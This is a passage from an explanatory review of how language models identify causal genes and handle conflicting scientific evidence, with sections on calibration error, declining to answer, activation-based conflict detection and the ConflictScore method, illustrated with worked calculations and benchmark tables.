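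The last row shows how strongly the scores influenced the model. When the gene names were moved to different scores, it usually chose whichever gene now had the top score. At 114 other loci, the system had failed to find the right gene, so the researchers had added it with a placeholder score. GPT-5.2 chose the right gene 59.4% of the time from names alone, but 7.6% of the time with the evidence. This resembles how Gemma 2 treated missing links as evidence against an effect.

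The evidence in this test left out the distances, the tissues and any text from papers, so richer evidence might have helped. The advantage of names alone was statistically significant in only one of three runs on the 135 loci, although it was clearer on a larger set of 182 loci, at 83.9% against 75.8%.

### Well-studied genes

In Shringarpure and colleagues' tests, language models and PoPS were more accurate when the causal gene had more publications, but the nearest-gene rule was not. In one study of the protein complement C4 in newborns' blood, Claude chose the gene C4A at every locus and was marked wrong every time. C4A encodes a form of that protein, so it was a natural guess for a model that relies on familiar links. The answer key may have been wrong at some of these loci.

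Curated networks have a similar bias, because they contain only relations that someone has studied. Fawkes and colleagues found that the genes their method predicted worst had fewer neighbours in the graph, although weak effects were a larger factor. Kim and colleagues could test explanations only where the graph contained a path that fitted the result, and they acknowledge that this may favour well-studied genes.

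Higher accuracy on famous genes doesn't by itself show bias, since biologists may have studied those genes because they matter. A fairer test would use loci where the causal gene has far fewer publications than one of its neighbours. A model that relies mainly on fame would choose the neighbour. A correct answer would also be most useful at those loci.

### Lookup, memory or reasoning

A system could answer these questions by copying similar results, recalling its training data, or working out how one gene affects another. Researchers can distinguish these by changing the prompt, but not from overall accuracy.

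| Change to the prompt | Copying similar results | Remembering | Reasoning from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace gene names with codes | Little change | Falls towards guessing | Little change |
| Remove measured outcomes | Falls towards guessing | Little change | Falls if the other evidence is weak |
| Change one "activates" to "represses" in the only path | Little change | Little change | Predicted direction reverses |

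A real system may combine copying, memory and causal reasoning, so these are only tendencies. For predicting gene activity, the strongest evidence points to copying, because simple averages came close to the language models in several tests. For naming genes at GWAS loci, it points to memory. The evidence for causal reasoning is weaker. The best of it is SUMMER's scores on direction, which lack a sound baseline, and the gains from training on explanations, which could occur even if the explanations were wrong.

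The third change would test causal reasoning most directly, and a system like PertReason already has the signed paths this test needs. Researchers would also need outcomes that the model can't have seen. For this reason, Wu, Littman and colleagues used HepG2 and Jurkat screens published after they had downloaded their databases, but those results have since been public long enough that a 2026 model may have trained on them.

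## Reporting conflict and declining to answer

Even with good evidence, a system may be unable to settle a question. For example, a biologist might ask whether lowering ATR changes CD47 in K562 cells, and the search might return only papers on irradiated tumours. When a system can't settle a question, it can limit its claim to a particular context, give a probability, describe both sides or decline to answer.

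| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Context-limited claim | "ATR signalling raises CD47 in irradiated colorectal cancer cells." |
| Probability | "There is about a 9% chance that lowering ATR changes CD47 mRNA in K562 cells." |
| Both sides | "Radiation raises CD47 through ATR in colorectal cancer, but it lowers CD47 in oropharyngeal cancer." |
| No answer | "None of these papers tested ATR in unirradiated leukaemia cells, so they can't settle the question." |

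The context-limited claim is well supported, but the biologist still has to judge whether it applies to leukaemia. The 9% comes from the earlier Bayes calculation, using the K562 base rate and one positive report. Declining to answer avoids making a false claim, but here it also withholds a true one, because the K562 screen did find an effect of ATR on CD47. That result doesn't make 9% a bad estimate, since about nine in every hundred claims given that probability should be true.

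Describing both sides is less useful when a known condition explains why the findings differ. According to *Roles of the phagocytosis checkpoint in radiotherapy*, CD47 mRNA in cervical and lung cancer cells fell during the first 24 hours after radiation but was elevated at 48 hours. A single claim that gave the times would cover both findings.

When answering, the model should also count studies rather than papers. A second review, *Targeting the CD47–SIRPα phagocytic checkpoint in cancer*, describes the same ATR pathway in colorectal cancer, but both reviews appear to rely on the study by Hsieh and colleagues.

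Models often choose the wrong kind of answer. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sets out how a model should respond to each kind of conflict in search results. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as recommended to only 36.2% of the questions on which sources gave different opinions. In the 40 failures the researchers read, the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one when opinions differed, and it often hedged when the sources agreed or one was just out of date.

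### How well confidence matches accuracy

A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about as often as its confidence implies. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It has 65% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The calibration error is

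0.6 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.14

A model can have a low calibration error even if it can't tell true claims from false ones. A model that gave every gene pair in the K562 key a probability of 2% would have almost no calibration error, but it would not identify any effects. Researchers therefore also report an AUROC for confidence, which measures how well a model's confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

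Han and colleagues calculated both measures in the HealthContradict test, which pairs each health question with one correct and one incorrect web page. The table shows averages for the six open models.

| Documents in the prompt | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 0.084 | 0.754 |
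| Both, incorrect first | 0.168 | 0.654 |

When the models saw only the incorrect page, their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some calibration error was unavoidable because Han and colleagues defined confidence as the higher of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can't fall below 0.5. The models were right 42.5% of the time, so even confidence of 0.5 on every answer would have given an error of 0.075. The actual error was six times that, so the incorrect page mostly made the models confidently wrong rather than unsure.

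The error differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When both pages were given, with the incorrect one first, the error was 0.022 for Meditron3-8B and 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B, but between 0.213 and 0.260 for the other four. These results may not apply to confidence that a model states in words, such as "80% sure", which *NOVA* (2026) evaluates with the same two measures.

### Why a conflicting document can raise confidence

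Adding a document that contradicts the first can lower a model's confidence or slightly raise it. When Han and colleagues added the incorrect page to a prompt that contained the correct one, average confidence fell by 4.8 percentage points with the correct page first and 6.0 points with the incorrect page first. When they started with the incorrect page and put the correct one before it, confidence rose slightly in five of the six models.

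They suggest that confidence often depends on which document dominates the answer, not on whether the documents disagree. For example, suppose the incorrect page leaves a model with log odds of −1 for "yes", so it answers "no" with 73% confidence. The correct page then adds 4, raising the log odds to +3. The model answers "yes" with 95% confidence, even though it has seen evidence on both sides.

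A rise like this can be justified, because the second document may be much better than the first. The larger problem is that adding the correct page first raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 82.5% but average confidence by only 0.6 points, so a user who saw only the confidence could not have told which set of answers to trust.

### Deciding when to decline

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as no answer, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below one in five. This rule requires calibrated confidence. In a cruder method, the system answers the questions it is most confident about and declines the rest, which requires only that its more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

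Ranking by confidence failed when the models had only the incorrect page. Declining the least confident answers slightly lowered accuracy on the remaining ones. Han and colleagues therefore added a second signal and ranked answers by

score = (1 − α)c − αr

where c is the model's confidence and r is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with confidence above 0.7. A separate detector, a logistic regression, estimates r from the model's uncertainty and from embeddings of the question and documents. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives the two signals equal weight.

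Suppose a model gives two answers.

| Answer | Confidence (c) | Risk (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.175 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35 |

The combined score ranks B above A, although A has the higher confidence. With a cutoff of 0.3, the system would give answer B and decline to give answer A.

The researchers chose cutoffs on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest. The table shows average accuracy on the questions the models answered.

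| Target share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: combined score | Both, incorrect first: confidence | Both, incorrect first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The bottom row exaggerates the gain somewhat, because models given only the incorrect page answered fewer questions with the combined score (22%) than with confidence alone (39%). Some models gave near-maximum confidence to so many answers that no confidence cutoff could select just a quarter of them. But the gain was also large for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered about a quarter of the questions with either method. Its accuracy was 63.6% with the combined score and 30.4% with confidence alone.

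Even the 72.6% is slightly below the score for always answering "no" on the whole benchmark. The test may also have been easier for the detector than real use would be. Many items share a question, and Han and colleagues don't report making sure that no question appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the detector could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong.

The method is hard to use mainly because the researchers trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents. A deployed system could not determine whether its documents were all wrong or only partly wrong, so it could not select the right detector.

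They also trained a detector to predict whether the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.3 from its level with only the correct page, instead of whether the answer was wrong. Its AUROC for finding errors was 0.460 when the model saw only the incorrect page and 0.581 when it saw both pages with the incorrect one first. The original detectors scored 0.718 and 0.725, and confidence alone also did better than the new detector, at 0.478 and 0.655. A drop in confidence is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which answers were wrong. Because this test changed the training label, it doesn't show how a detector trained on one arrangement of pages would perform on another.

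#### Checking a claim one condition at a time

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to answer without using a detector trained on past errors. A language model splits a claim into conditions, such as the population, the treatment and the direction of the effect. A smaller model then scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The margin for a condition is the absolute difference between its highest support score and its highest contradiction score. Strong evidence on both sides produces a small margin, and the system declines to answer if its confidence is too low.

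However, the system sets its confidence to the largest margin among the essential conditions. Suppose the papers clearly used K562 cells, with scores of 0.9 for and 0 against, but disagree about whether CD47 changed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.85. The margins are 0.9 and 0.05, so the system's confidence is 0.9 and it answers, even though the papers disagree about the effect itself. It would probably reject the claim, because its rules give contradiction priority over support. If it used the smallest margin instead, it would decline to answer.

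Answering only the 80% of items with the highest confidence reduced the error rate from about 60% to 51% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, it slightly increased the error rate for all six language models tested. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, rose from 65.0% to 65.6%.

### Detecting conflict from a model's activations

A model may contain information about a conflict that doesn't appear in its answer. Each layer of the model represents the prompt as long lists of numbers called hidden activations. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used these activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory.

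They started with 2,391 general questions and replaced names in the documents with invented ones, so models could not answer from memory. They made three sets of five documents for each question. One set included a document with the answer, and another had no such document. The third included the document with the answer and a copy that gave a different answer.

For each of 16 open models, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a logistic regression to identify the type of evidence. They used the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions, usually one near the middle of the model. Accuracy on new questions ranged from 69% for a model with 90 million parameters to 91% for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 33% for guessing. The table compares the classifier with the best of several prompts that told the model to say when evidence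 was missing or contradictory.

| Model | Best prompt | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 91% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% |

The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kind. Several of the models also had no training in following instructions and answered every question. The tie for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test, suggests that prompting might work as well in other reasoning models. But across the four main prompts, gpt-oss-20b identified 58% of the contradictory sets on average, compared with 84% for the classifier.

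The classifier became less accurate with more documents. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 84% with five documents to 72% with 20, or to 68% when the researchers trained the classifier only on sets of five documents. This matters for biology, where Newsham and colleagues gave Gemma 2 up to 100 passages per gene pair.

Huq and colleagues also applied four of the classifiers to RAGTruth, a collection based on web passages, but they did not test scientific text. RAGTruth has no labels for contradictory evidence, so this tested only whether the classifiers could distinguish sufficient from insufficient evidence. Accuracy was 84% to 92%, but the average F1 for the two classes was 0.63 to 0.65, so the classifiers probably did much worse on the rarer class.

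The contradictions in the main test were also simple, because a document gave one name and its copy gave another. Nobody has shown that activations distinguish a direct contradiction from a contextual disagreement. The method requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

### Measuring the conflict an answer leaves out

Another approach is to check an answer after the model has written it. *ConflictScore* introduces a method that uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then calculates two scores, both of which are better when lower:

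- the share of claims that are in conflict
- the average, across claims, of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose three papers report that ATR raises CD47 in irradiated colorectal cancer cells, and a fourth reports no effect in leukaemia cells. An answer makes two claims, that ATR raises CD47 and that CD47 protects cells from the immune system. All four papers support the second claim. The share of claims in conflict is 1/2, and the average ratio is (1/4 + 0)/2 = 0.125.

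Suppose the answer is instead that ATR raises CD47 in irradiated colorectal cancer cells but not in leukaemia cells. The method counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of it, so all four papers count as supporting this claim and both scores fall to zero. The method therefore favours claims limited to particular contexts, as long as the model doesn't split them into separate parts.

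#### Telling models to hedge

The researchers used the method to test whether instructions to hedge make models acknowledge conflict. They gave three models contradictory web pages on 100 disputed subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflict | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
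| Be cautious and acknowledge conflict | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Detailed rules on hedging and naming sources | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

The short instruction helped slightly, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B perform worse than it did with no instruction. The scoring may be part of the reason. If a report attributes one finding to paper A and the opposite finding to paper B, the scoring may count these as two separate claims, each in conflict with the other paper. A reader would see a balanced account, but the score would be as bad as if the report had ignored the conflict. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the instructions.

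*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to choose hedging words without relying on how cautiously the model already writes. The system adjusts the model's confidence using answers already marked right or wrong, looks up hedging phrases that match the adjusted figure, and rewrites the answer with them. It learns the adjustment from the first 30% of each dataset, so a biologist using it would need similar questions with known answers.

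#### Giving the model a second attempt

*ConflictScore* also tested showing models the conflicts that its method had found and asking them to answer again. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four models scored 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary retrieval, and 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt to pay attention to the evidence. Some of this gain could come from having a second attempt, which the other methods did not allow.

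The feedback sometimes led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After receiving feedback on the conflicts, it changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing was illegal too. The method gives every document equal weight, so it can't identify when the majority is unreliable.
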